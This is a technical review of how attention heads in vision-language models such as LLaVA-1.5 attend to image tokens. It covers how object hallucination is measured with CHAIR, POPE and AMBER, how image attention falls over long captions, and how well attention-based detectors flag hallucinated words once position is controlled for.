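# Attention Heads That Read the Image, and Interventions on Them to Reduce Hallucination in Vision-Language Models

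## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how object hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image alongside text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. These models often name things that are not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) described the same fault in earlier captioning systems. Its opening example is a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One system captioned it correctly, but another added that she was sitting on a bench, though there was none.

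One line of research looks for the source of these errors in individual attention heads, which researchers can switch off one at a time. A vision-language model of modest size has about a thousand of them.

### From picture to tokens

Much of this research uses a single model, LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built from two existing networks and a small connecting piece in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The image network is CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures paired with text. It takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and outputs one vector per patch, for a total of 576 (*Imp*, 2024). The encoder shares information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may also contain information about the kite next to it.

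The connecting piece, or projector, is a two-layer network that converts each of these vectors to the size of the vectors that represent words. The converted vectors are called image tokens. The language model is Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version researchers study most. It takes the 576 image tokens and the prompt's tokens as one sequence and processes both with the same weights.

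Vicuna was already able to generate text long before it was given images. Liu and colleagues trained the projector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained the projector and language model together on 665,000 instruction examples. The finished model therefore retains patterns learned from text alone, which researchers call the language prior. For example, "fork" is a likely next word after "a plate of food with broccoli and a", whatever the image shows. Rohrbach and colleagues took this example from a real caption for an image with no fork, and found that a model trained only on text ranked "fork" as the most likely next word.

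The model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the sequence. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Everything the model has written becomes input for the next step, including any object it has wrongly named.

### Layers, heads and attention weights

The language model is a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

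An attention head is one unit of the attention part. From the vector at the current position it computes a query, and from every position up to and including the current one it computes a key and a value. The dot product of query and key gives a score for how relevant that position is. The head then turns the scores into weights and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

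Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key, which is 128 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so a head that puts more weight on the image puts less on the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out two properties that make attention heads convenient to study. First, the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can remove one head's contribution without changing the layer's other heads, although later layers do receive the altered sum. Second, separate sets of parameters determine where a head attends and what it copies from there, so an attention map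 shows where the head attends but not what it copies.

Researchers mostly summarise the map with one number. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define a head's image attention as the sum of its attention weights on image tokens. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, write it as a share:

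$$\text{image attention}_h=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{image}}\alpha_{h,i}}{\sum_{j}\alpha_{h,j}}$$

where α is the weight that head h puts on a position and j runs over all positions. Since the weights sum to one, the two definitions agree.

Image attention depends partly on how many image tokens there are. With 576 image tokens and 100 text tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would have an image attention of 0.85. Image attention also sums the weight over the whole image, so a head that attends to an empty corner can score as high as one that attends to the object in question.

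### Why researchers suspect single heads

The feed-forward networks process each position separately, so any image information that influences the word being generated must have passed through an attention head. It can take more than one step to get there. A head in an early layer can copy image content to a position in the prompt, and a later head can read it from there. The later head then passes on visual information even though its image attention is near zero.

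Individual heads learn different tasks, as Vaswani and colleagues observed, which is largely why it matters that heads carry the information. The best-known example in text-only models bears directly on hallucination. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. They counted how often each head's strongest attention weight fell on the token the model was copying from that sentence. Only about 3% to 6% of heads, which they call retrieval heads, did this for at least a tenth of the sentence's tokens.

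When the top 50 retrieval heads were switched off, or masked, every model tested scored below 50 on the retrieval test. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm, which is consistent with retrieval heads being the ones that copy information from the document. The masked models still wrote fluently, but one answered that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to go to the beach, when the document recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. *DySCO* (2026), a later study of long documents, also reports that under 5% of attention heads are retrieval heads.

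Attention heads that read an image are loosely analogous to retrieval heads, because the image is also context that the model has to use. But Wu and colleagues recognised a retrieval head by checking that the word it attended to was the word the model wrote, and an image token is not a word. Finding the equivalent heads in a vision-language model requires another criterion, and a different criterion can pick out different heads.

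There is direct evidence of specialisation in vision-language models too. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that intervening on 16 or 32 selected heads in LLaVA seriously disrupted its ability to classify images. The control was a random set of heads with the same number in each layer, which accounts for the possibility that heads in some layers matter more than heads in others. In newer models from the Qwen, Intern and Gemma families, *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that the heads most involved in visual tasks put most of their attention on image tokens, while those involved in recalling language knowledge put most of theirs on text. Overall, Gemma leaned towards the image and the other two families towards text, so the same level of image attention may be high for one model and ordinary for another.

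### Counting hallucinated objects

Object hallucination means naming or affirming an object that the image does not show. Getting an object's colour, count or position wrong is a different kind of error. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that roughly half of hallucinated objects came from the ten most frequent object types in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects and human captions. This fits a language prior, although frequent objects in the training data could also bias how the model interprets the image itself.

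The standard measure for captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program searches each caption for 80 types of object that COCO labels, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, and a rule so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It compares the result with the objects known to be in the image. That list combines the COCO labels with the objects in the human captions, because either source alone misses things: COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see. CHAIR has two versions:

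$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

If four captions mention 20 objects in total and three of those mentions are hallucinated, two in one caption and one in another, then CHAIRs is 2/4, or 0.50, and CHAIRi is 3/20, or 0.15. The same output can sound alarming or tolerable depending on which figure an author puts first. CHAIRs also tends to rise as captions mention more objects, since a single hallucinated object is enough for the whole caption to count as hallucinated.

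The main weakness of CHAIR is that neither of its scores counts the objects a caption leaves out, so a model can score better by naming fewer objects. Suppose the four images contain 25 objects and the captions name 17 of them. If the model had named only two objects per image, both correctly, both CHAIR scores would be a perfect zero, but the captions would miss 17 objects instead of 8.

Object recall makes this visible. It is the share of the objects really in the image that the caption mentions, 17/25 or 0.68 for the full captions and 8/25 or 0.32 for the clipped ones. Many authors combine it with precision, which *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) defines as one minus CHAIRi, into a single score, F1:

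$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The full captions get an F1 of 0.76 and the clipped ones 0.48, which reverses the order that CHAIR gave.

Some people think recall should count for less. Captions are summaries, as Rohrbach and colleagues note, and some visually impaired users prefer a correct description to a complete one, while others want coverage. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) accordingly includes a variant of the F score that weights precision far more heavily. That is defensible for evaluating a finished product, but recall is hard to do without when judging whether a change to some attention heads has improved how a model uses the image. Without it, a model that only mentions fewer objects could be mistaken for one that uses the image better.

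CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt's wording. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". CHAIR also checks only the 80 object types in COCO, which don't include lamps, so an invented lamp isn't counted as a hallucination.

### Yes/no questions and broader tests

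Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a test that does not depend on parsing captions. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. Its three splits differ in how the absent objects are chosen. In the random split they are arbitrary, and in the popular split they are the most frequent objects in the dataset. In the adversarial split they are the objects that most often appear together with those in the image, such as a keyboard when the image shows a laptop but no keyboard. This last split is usually the hardest, since a model that guesses from context will guess wrong.

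The usual version of POPE has 500 images per dataset and six questions per image in each split, or 27,000 questions over three datasets, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). In the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the random, popular and adversarial splits. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 of 66.7, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. MultiModal-GPT, an early model that Li and colleagues tested, answered yes to almost every question. The labels also contain errors, and when *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the COCO images behind the benchmark, the ranking of models shifted noticeably. A gain of a point or so on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a model hallucinates less.

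Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, put both kinds of test into one benchmark. They collected 1,004 images from test sets and copyright-free sources, to avoid pictures that the models had trained on, and labelled all visible objects, down to the floor and the carpet. For descriptions AMBER has four scores:

- CHAIR, the hallucinated share of object mentions, averaged over responses;
- Cover, the share of the labelled objects that the description mentions, in effect object recall;
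- Hal, the share of descriptions with any hallucination;
- Cog, the share of mentions that fall on a list of absent objects which annotators thought a model was likely to imagine.

Its yes/no questions extend to attributes, such as whether a dog is lying or running, and to whether two objects touch. Wang and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 covered more of the scene than LLaVA-1.5 (63% against 51%) but also hallucinated more, with a CHAIR of 13.6% against 7.8%. GPT-4V covered more than either model and hallucinated less, so higher coverage does not always come with more hallucination.

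### How common the errors are

Measured rates depend on the images, the prompt and the length allowed, so comparisons are safest within one study. When Sandhu and colleagues raised the caption limit from 64 to 128 tokens, the baseline CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 0.28 to 0.51. The following percentages come from *HaloProbe*, in which Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding and the same prompt to ask each model for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images.

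| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.6 | 15.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 | 8.0 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 | 8.7 | 74.5 |

The newer models hallucinate far less, but a quarter to a third of their detailed captions still contain an object that is not in the image. If precision is one minus CHAIRi here as well, the F1 scores imply an object recall of about 67% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 63% for the two newer models, so the newer models may hallucinate less partly because they name fewer objects.

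Zohrabi and colleagues list reliance on older models as a limitation of earlier work, and this applies especially to research on single heads. Yang and colleagues worked mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2025, and Sandhu and colleagues were still using it in August 2026. The model makes many errors, which gives researchers plenty of hallucinated words to analyse, but the heads they find may not have counterparts in a model that makes half as many such errors.

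### What would count as evidence against a head

When describing a kitchen photograph from Sandhu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly mentioned a refrigerator and then added an oven that the image did not support. If a researcher found that a certain head put little weight on the image while the model wrote "oven", they would know only where that head attended, since many other heads may have attended the same way.

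The observation is stronger evidence if low image attention predicts hallucinated words across thousands of captions. Even then, the head may only reflect a state that another part of the model caused. Removing the head's output is a better test. If the probability of "oven" drops, the answer depended on that head, at least in that model and for that prompt.

But the mention of the refrigerator may have depended on the head too. A head can pass any of the earlier tests and still fail the most demanding one, which is to show that intervening on it improves captions without losing too many real objects, too much fluency or too much of whatever else the head was doing.

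## How attention to the image falls as the text grows longer

When a vision-language model writes the first word of a caption, its attention heads can attend only to the image and the prompt. By the hundredth word, they can also attend to everything the model has written, and on average they put much less weight on the image. Hallucinated objects also tend to appear late in a caption, so many researchers suspect that the drop in attention to the image causes them.

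The idea goes back to Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024). In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, they computed LLaVA's next-word probabilities with and without the image, and used the distance between the two, rather than attention, to measure how much the image mattered. Over captions of COCO photographs, this distance shrank as the text grew, while the number of hallucinated objects rose. Favero and colleagues called the effect "conditioning dilution" and pointed out that it need not be a fault, because the text may already contain what the model needed from the image. For instance, a model can complete "Peanut bu" without any picture.

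In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that as 5,000 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B went on, attention to image tokens fell and the share of hallucinated objects rose. The image's influence shrank even on nouns, so the decline is not merely due to later text containing more words like "is" and "the".

### How far it falls

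Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, measured the decline in eight models. Each model described 500 COCO images under greedy decoding, with a limit of 512 tokens per caption. At every step they averaged image attention over all layers and heads, and they divided each caption into 20 equal parts so that captions of different lengths could be compared. From the first part to the last, image attention fell by 53% (InternVL3) to 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven models. It fell by 26% in InstructBLIP, which compresses each image into 32 tokens.

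To check whether the average decline came from only a few heads, Yang, Cui and colleagues compared the first and last fifths of the captions head by head in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. Image attention fell in 91.1% to 99.5% of layer-head pairs. In a model with 1,024 heads, the lower figure would leave about 90 heads where it did not fall.

The pattern also appears when models reason step by step before answering. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 families through answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Image attention peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily. The highest image attention of any head at each step also fell. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes the same shift in attention from image to text in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model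 trained to reason at length.

Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, asked models to list the coordinates of every point in a scatter plot. A single reply can contain hundreds of points, and a program can check them. The researchers recorded attention in one of their five models, a version of Gemma 4 31B fine-tuned on biomedical charts, and averaged it over the heads in its ten full-attention layers. In all 50 real charts they examined, attention to the image fell over the course of the output and attention to the model's own text rose.

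### Arithmetic or a change of behaviour

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a head's attention weights sum to one and every new token takes a share from the others. For a given query, image attention is

$$\text{image attention}=\frac{A_{\text{image}}}{A_{\text{image}}+A_{\text{prompt}}+A_{\text{written}}}$$

where each A is the sum of the exponentiated scores of one group of tokens: the image, the text of the prompt, and the text the model has written. Each new word adds to the last term, and the fraction falls even if nothing else changes. Suppose that all scores are equal and that 576 image tokens share the sequence with 64 text tokens. Image attention is then 576/640, or 90%. After 256 more text tokens it is 576/896, or 64%, although the head treats every image token exactly as before.

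Yang, Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to this dilution. Their argument holds for a fixed query, but each new word has its own query, so the scores of the image tokens can change too. The measured falls also show that equal scores are a poor approximation. LLaVA-1.5's captions in their study averaged 84 words, or roughly 110 tokens. With equal scores, that much text would lower image attention by about 15%, but the measured fall was more than half. Equal scores would also have put InstructBLIP among the models that lost most, because it has so few image tokens, but it lost least. Either the words a model has written get higher scores than the average image token, or the scores change during the caption, or both. The fall in average attention does not show which.

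Comparing attention to the image with attention to the prompt can separate the effect of added text from a change in the attention scores. The image and prompt are both there from the start and neither grows, so for a given query, new text reduces attention to each by the same proportion. In the example above, the image gets nine times as much attention as the prompt, both before and after the 256 extra tokens. If that ratio changes, the scores for the image or the prompt have changed.

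Goel and colleagues made this comparison and found that image attention also fell relative to the prompt in 38 of the 50 real charts. If the ratio had drifted at random, we would expect it to fall in about 25. Dilution is therefore probably not the whole explanation in this model, though 12 charts showed no relative fall. Writing coordinates is also an unusual task, so the result may not carry over to captions.

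### Hallucinations come late in a caption

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent figures on position in the text, in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*. They had InternVL3.5-14B describe 100 AMBER images in ten languages, then divided each description into thirds by token count.

| Part of the description | Object mentions | Hallucinated mentions | Hallucinated share, averaged over languages |
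|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1,734 | 26 | 1.43% |
| Middle third | 1,255 | 36 | 2.84% |
| Last third | 1,150 | 73 | 6.55% |

The last third had a higher rate than the first in all ten languages. The difference was 5.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.88 to 7.56, which is wide because there were few hallucinated mentions. The pattern remained after 89 descriptions that had hit the length limit were removed.

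Yang, Cui and colleagues tested eight models and found that hallucinated objects came later than correct ones in the same caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of the caption's length. Hallucinated objects also received 0.1% to 9.7% less image attention, a small gap compared with the overall decline of 26% to 80%. Some of this gap would appear even if attention had nothing to do with hallucination, because later words of every kind receive less image attention.

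Raw attention misses image information that reaches a word indirectly, through text positions. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) instead used relevancy maps, which trace each input token's contribution through all the layers. In InstructBLIP, the image's share of relevancy also declined with position, and hallucinated words came later and had a lower image share than correct ones. The link between low image share and hallucination therefore still appears when indirect contributions are counted, but both change with position, which could explain the link.

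One alternative explanation is that the objects mentioned late in a description are harder to recognise. A model that starts with the large and obvious objects has only small or doubtful ones left for its last sentences. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument, that once a model runs out of objects it can recognise, it adds plausible ones to keep the description complete and coherent.

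Researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images in two experiments. In one, they cropped each image to about a third of its area. In the other, they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked for further details. Hallucinations came earlier in the response in both cases. Dilution could also explain the second result, since the added sentences compete with the image for attention. The cropping result is harder to explain by dilution, because LLaVA-1.5 still gets 576 image tokens from a crop. However, the crop may also remove objects that the rest of the scene still suggests, which would make early errors more likely for a different reason.

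### Whether the loss of attention causes the errors

The most direct evidence that attention to the image falls as the text grows longer comes from research on reasoning models. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy first rose with more reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on seeing the image correctly, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

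GPT-5 classified 55.23% of the wrong answers from one model, Vision-R1, as misperceptions of the image and 33.05% as faults in logic. Stopping earlier would have avoided an estimated 32.35% of the perception errors. That estimate is generous, because an error counted as avoidable if any of several earlier stops gave the right answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

Tian and colleagues call the suspected cause "visual forgetting". They plot it for a single example from a mathematics benchmark, in which attention to the image fell almost to zero. When they inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, image attention jumped each time in that example, and average accuracy across the benchmarks was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also raised image attention and improved accuracy, though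 by less. Dilution cannot explain that rise in attention, because the sentence only adds text.

These gains show that giving the model the image again helps, but they are weaker evidence that lost attention caused the errors, because a second copy of the image changes more than the attention weights. Its tokens come after part of the reasoning and can use information from it, which the first copy's tokens could not.

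Shortening the text is another way to test the idea, since it gives the image a larger share of the attention without adding anything to the image. Min and colleagues replaced a model's earlier sentences with a summary when it was choosing words that depend on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered CHAIRs from 51.5 to 43.0 with no loss of object recall. But the summary may also have helped by leaving out phrases that would have led the model to invent another object.

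Visual attention can fall over the course of a description without the description going wrong, which is evidence against a simple causal link. *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied video models that fall into repeating the same phrases. It compared the first and last 50 tokens of descriptions written by one such model, LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2-Video-Only. The share of attention on the video fell from 19.3% to 9.6% in repetitive descriptions and from 19.0% to 9.5% in sound ones. Because attention halves in sound descriptions too, the drop in repetitive ones is not enough to show that it causes the repetition. Repetition is a different fault from hallucination, so low attention could still cause a model to invent objects.

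Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all the image tokens partway through a model's reasoning. This removed up to 59% of the tokens in the full prompt with only a very small drop in performance. By that point the models had evidently carried most of what they needed from the image into the text or its hidden states. Favero and colleagues had allowed for this harmless explanation of the falling attention.

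Falling attention to the image may do more harm in captioning than in reasoning, because each new sentence of a caption needs new information from the image. *Don't Blink* (2026) similarly suggests that the harm depends on whether a task requires the model to keep referring to the image. Reading points off a chart clearly does, and there is strong evidence that later output is worse on this task. All five models that Goel and colleagues tested were less precise in the last quarter of their output than in the first, by 10 to 22 percentage points on real scatter plots.

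The models write points from left to right, so precision might be lower on later points because the right-hand side of a chart is harder to read. To check this, Goel and colleagues mirrored synthetic charts, so that the points written early came late and those written late came early. On charts with a single data series, precision on the same content was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when a model wrote it late. Mirroring also moves the points to the other side of the image, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop in every model.

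Later output can also be less accurate because a model that continues from its own output continues from its own mistakes. Goel and colleagues separated this effect from that of length by giving the fine-tuned model a prefix of between 20 and 200 correct points and letting it continue from the same place in the chart. Precision on the next 50 points was 56.7% after 20 correct points and 58.0% after 200, so the longer prefix did not reduce precision.

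They take this as a sign that what matters is how much the model itself has written, but the test is not sensitive enough to settle the question. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.4 points of precision to a gain of 6.4 per 100 points of prefix. That range includes the loss the same model showed in the mirrored charts, about 2.8 points of precision per 100 points written.

The attention records from the chart study are ambiguous in the same way. In some synthetic charts, the model stopped following the data and began to write regular grids or copied series. Image attention was 5.8 percentage points lower after the onset of this collapse than just before it. The drop may have caused the collapse, or the model may no longer have needed the image once it started copying its own pattern. To examine individual errors, Goel and colleagues compared correct and incorrect points at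 the same position in the output and found a difference in image attention of 0.1 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

Tracking attention over the course of a text can show that attention to the image declines, but not whether low attention matters, because early and late words also differ in the length of the preceding text, the difficulty of the remaining objects and the number of earlier mistakes. Finding out whether it matters requires comparing words at the same position, as does any attempt to detect hallucinations from attention. The decline also doesn't show which heads are responsible, because it occurs in nearly all of them.

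## Whether attention to the image can reveal a hallucinated word

If a model attended less to the image whenever it named an absent object, a program could flag those words as the model wrote them. This would take almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the attention weights. Several groups have built detectors on this idea, and their scores are high. But attention to the image falls over the course of a caption, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late, so a detector may only be measuring a word's position in the caption.

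### The case for image attention

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images and collected the words for objects, 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated. For each word they took the image attention of every head in layers 5 to 18, averaged it over the heads in each layer and added up the layers. They call the result SVAR, for summed visual attention ratio:

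$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{-}18}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{image attention}_{\ell,h}$$

H is the number of heads per layer. With 14 layers, SVAR can range from 0 to 14. Real objects had clearly higher values than hallucinated ones, also in the 13B version of the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a word receives information from the image in these layers, and that it is more likely to be wrong if it receives too little.

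Researchers usually score such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a random hallucinated word as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. Accuracy is a poor substitute because most object words are real. In a test by Zohrabi and colleagues, a detector with no useful inputs reached 84.6% accuracy by calling nearly every word real, but its AUROC was 50.1%.

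SVAR reached an AUROC of 74%. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small neural network on labelled words, which reached 90.19%, and later comparisons often cite this second figure. The network received the image attention of each of the 448 heads in layers 5 to 18 as a separate input. Training accounts for some of the 16-point gap, but the gap also suggests that averaging over heads discards information.

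The network scored 89.57% with layers 0 to 4 alone and 90.28% with all 32 layers, so choosing the middle layers made little difference. Whatever it had learned to recognise was therefore present in most of the model. One possibility is position in the caption, which affects attention just as widely.

### Position and first mention

Zohrabi and colleagues tested this directly, also using LLaVA-1.5-7B, on its captions of 5,000 COCO images. They averaged image attention over all heads in layers 5 to 18, counting only the 20 image patches that received the most. When they pooled all object words, words for objects in the image had higher image attention than hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues had found. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, the hallucinated ones had equal or higher attention at most positions.

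Both could be true if, for example, attention fell from early to late in a caption, hallucinated words got slightly more of it than real ones at every position, and most real words came early.

| Object words | Attention when early | Attention when late | Share that come early | Average over all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

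The average for real words is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.26, and for hallucinated words it is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12, or 0.16. Hallucinated words have more attention in both halves of the caption and much less overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In general, the pooled average for each kind of word depends on where its words fall:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid y]=\sum_t p(t\mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid y,t]$$

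Here A is image attention, y is whether the object is real or hallucinated, and t is the position. The first factor in the sum differs so much between real and hallucinated words that it outweighs the second.

The example also shows why a good detection score is weak evidence that attention reveals hallucination. If every word had exactly the attention in the table, a detector that treated low attention as the warning sign would have an AUROC of 64%, even though hallucinated words get more attention than correct ones at every position. A detector that used only whether a word came early or late would reach 80%.

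A second confounder has the opposite effect. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions that object again. Real objects tend to come up repeatedly in a caption, but most hallucinated ones appear only once. First mentions therefore make up a larger share of hallucinated words, which raises their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

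The pattern also depends on the layer. In the first ten layers, attention to the image at an object's first mention fell quickly with position in the text and barely differed between real and hallucinated objects. In the last ten layers, it was much steadier and sometimes higher for hallucinated objects.

SVAR may still help detect hallucinated words, because words late in the output are wrong more often. But the pooled difference in SVAR is no longer good evidence that too little attention to the image causes the errors. SVAR would also be least reliable for detecting errors that position doesn't predict, such as an invented object in the first sentence.

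### Attention to the model's own text

Attention weights sum to one, so attention that doesn't go to the image goes to other tokens, and a detector can measure that too. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) adds up the attention that an object word gives to everything the model has already written, averaged over the heads of the first layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images, this score had an AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 81.5% for SVAR. Averaged over three models and two datasets, it had 85.0% and SVAR had 80.3%. SVAR's 81.5% is well above the 74% that Jiang and colleagues measured for the same model, so small differences between studies mean little.

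Hoang-Xuan and colleagues think that the model sometimes switches to inferring the next object from its own text and mostly ignoring the image. This is plausible, but their score is obviously linked to position in the text, because it starts at zero, when the model has written nothing, and adds up more tokens with every word. Their main comparisons do not hold position fixed.

Their own results suggest that position explains much of the score. They also tried first-layer attention to the image, to the instructions and to the marker that opens the sequence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, all four scores had AUROCs between 83.1% and 84.2%. The opening marker comes before the image and contains no information about it, yet attention to the marker was almost as good a detector as attention to the image. Dilution of attention as the caption gets longer would produce this result. In Shikra, another 7B model,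 attention to the model's own text was a better detector than attention to the image (84.5% against 77.0%), but attention to the opening marker still reached 82.1%.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues have a second argument that does not use attention. They kept the text of a caption, replaced the image with others from the dataset, and measured how much the model's score for the object word dropped. The score dropped less for hallucinated words, and the size of the drop distinguished them from correct ones with an AUROC of 76.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is better evidence that the model was relying on text, because it measures the image's effect on the word. The word's position in the caption could still contribute to the difference, since Favero and colleagues found that the image's influence on the next word shrinks as a caption grows.

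### Patterns across single heads

Averages over heads are therefore doubtful, but the network that Jiang and colleagues trained on single heads did far better than the average over heads. Zohrabi and colleagues built HaloProbe, a two-part detector, to find out how much of such an advantage remains after controlling for position.

The first part, the prior, uses only a word's position and a count of the object's mentions to estimate the probability g that the object is real. The second part, a small network, mostly receives attention statistics. For each of the 1,024 heads, these describe how strongly the head attends to its 20 most attended patches and how evenly it spreads that attention, both at the object word and one step later. The network also receives position, repetition, and three measures of the model's confidence in its choice of word.

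Zohrabi and colleagues trained this second network on rebalanced data, in which a word with a given position and repetition count was equally likely to be real or hallucinated. Position and repetition alone then say nothing about the answer, so the network has to learn from the other inputs. If f is its estimate that the object is real, Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

$$p(\text{real})=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

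Suppose the internal signals suggest that a word is hallucinated, with f at 0.3. Early in a caption, where 95% of the words checked are real, the combined estimate is 0.89 and the detector accepts the word. Late in a caption, where only 60% are real, the estimate is 0.39 and the detector flags it.

HaloProbe had an AUROC of 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of its inputs with random noise to see which inputs this score depended on.

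| Inputs that remained | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position, repetition and first mention | 81.7% |
| The same, with the model's confidence | 82.8% |
| The same, with per-head attention instead of confidence | 92.9% |
| Per-head attention and confidence only | 92.1% |
| All inputs | 93.5% |

The detector performed about as well without attention weights as SVAR or the score from Hoang-Xuan and colleagues. Adding per-head attention improved its performance by more than ten points. The 92.1% for internal signals alone is harder to interpret, because the attention of many heads changes with position, and a network could use it to infer how far along the caption is.

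When real and hallucinated words were equally common at each position in the test data, the second network's AUROC fell from 92.3% to 87.7%. Position had therefore helped the network, but it kept most of its ability to tell the words apart. Some of that ability may come from repetition, since the network still received the count of mentions and the test was balanced only by position.

Zohrabi and colleagues also tested the words whose position is most misleading, which are hallucinated objects at positions 10 to 30 and real ones at positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe classified 62.3% of these correctly, and a network with ordinary training 52.7%, barely better than chance. The prior works against HaloProbe on these words by design, but users also have little other reason to suspect the early hallucinations.

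Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, came to a similar view of single heads from a different set of measurements. They divided each head's attention into four shares, which go to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. A head's average shares over correct words are what they call its faithful role. For each new word they compute how far the head departs from that role:

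$$r=\frac{\pi-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where π is the head's current share for one of the four sources, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that share over correct words. Their detector is a logistic regression, which gives each head's departures a fixed weight and adds them up, after a transformation that removes the redundancy between shares that sum to one. Its AUROC averaged 93.23% over six models and four benchmarks. On COCO captions it was 92.93% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 96.97% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the signal is not peculiar to older models.

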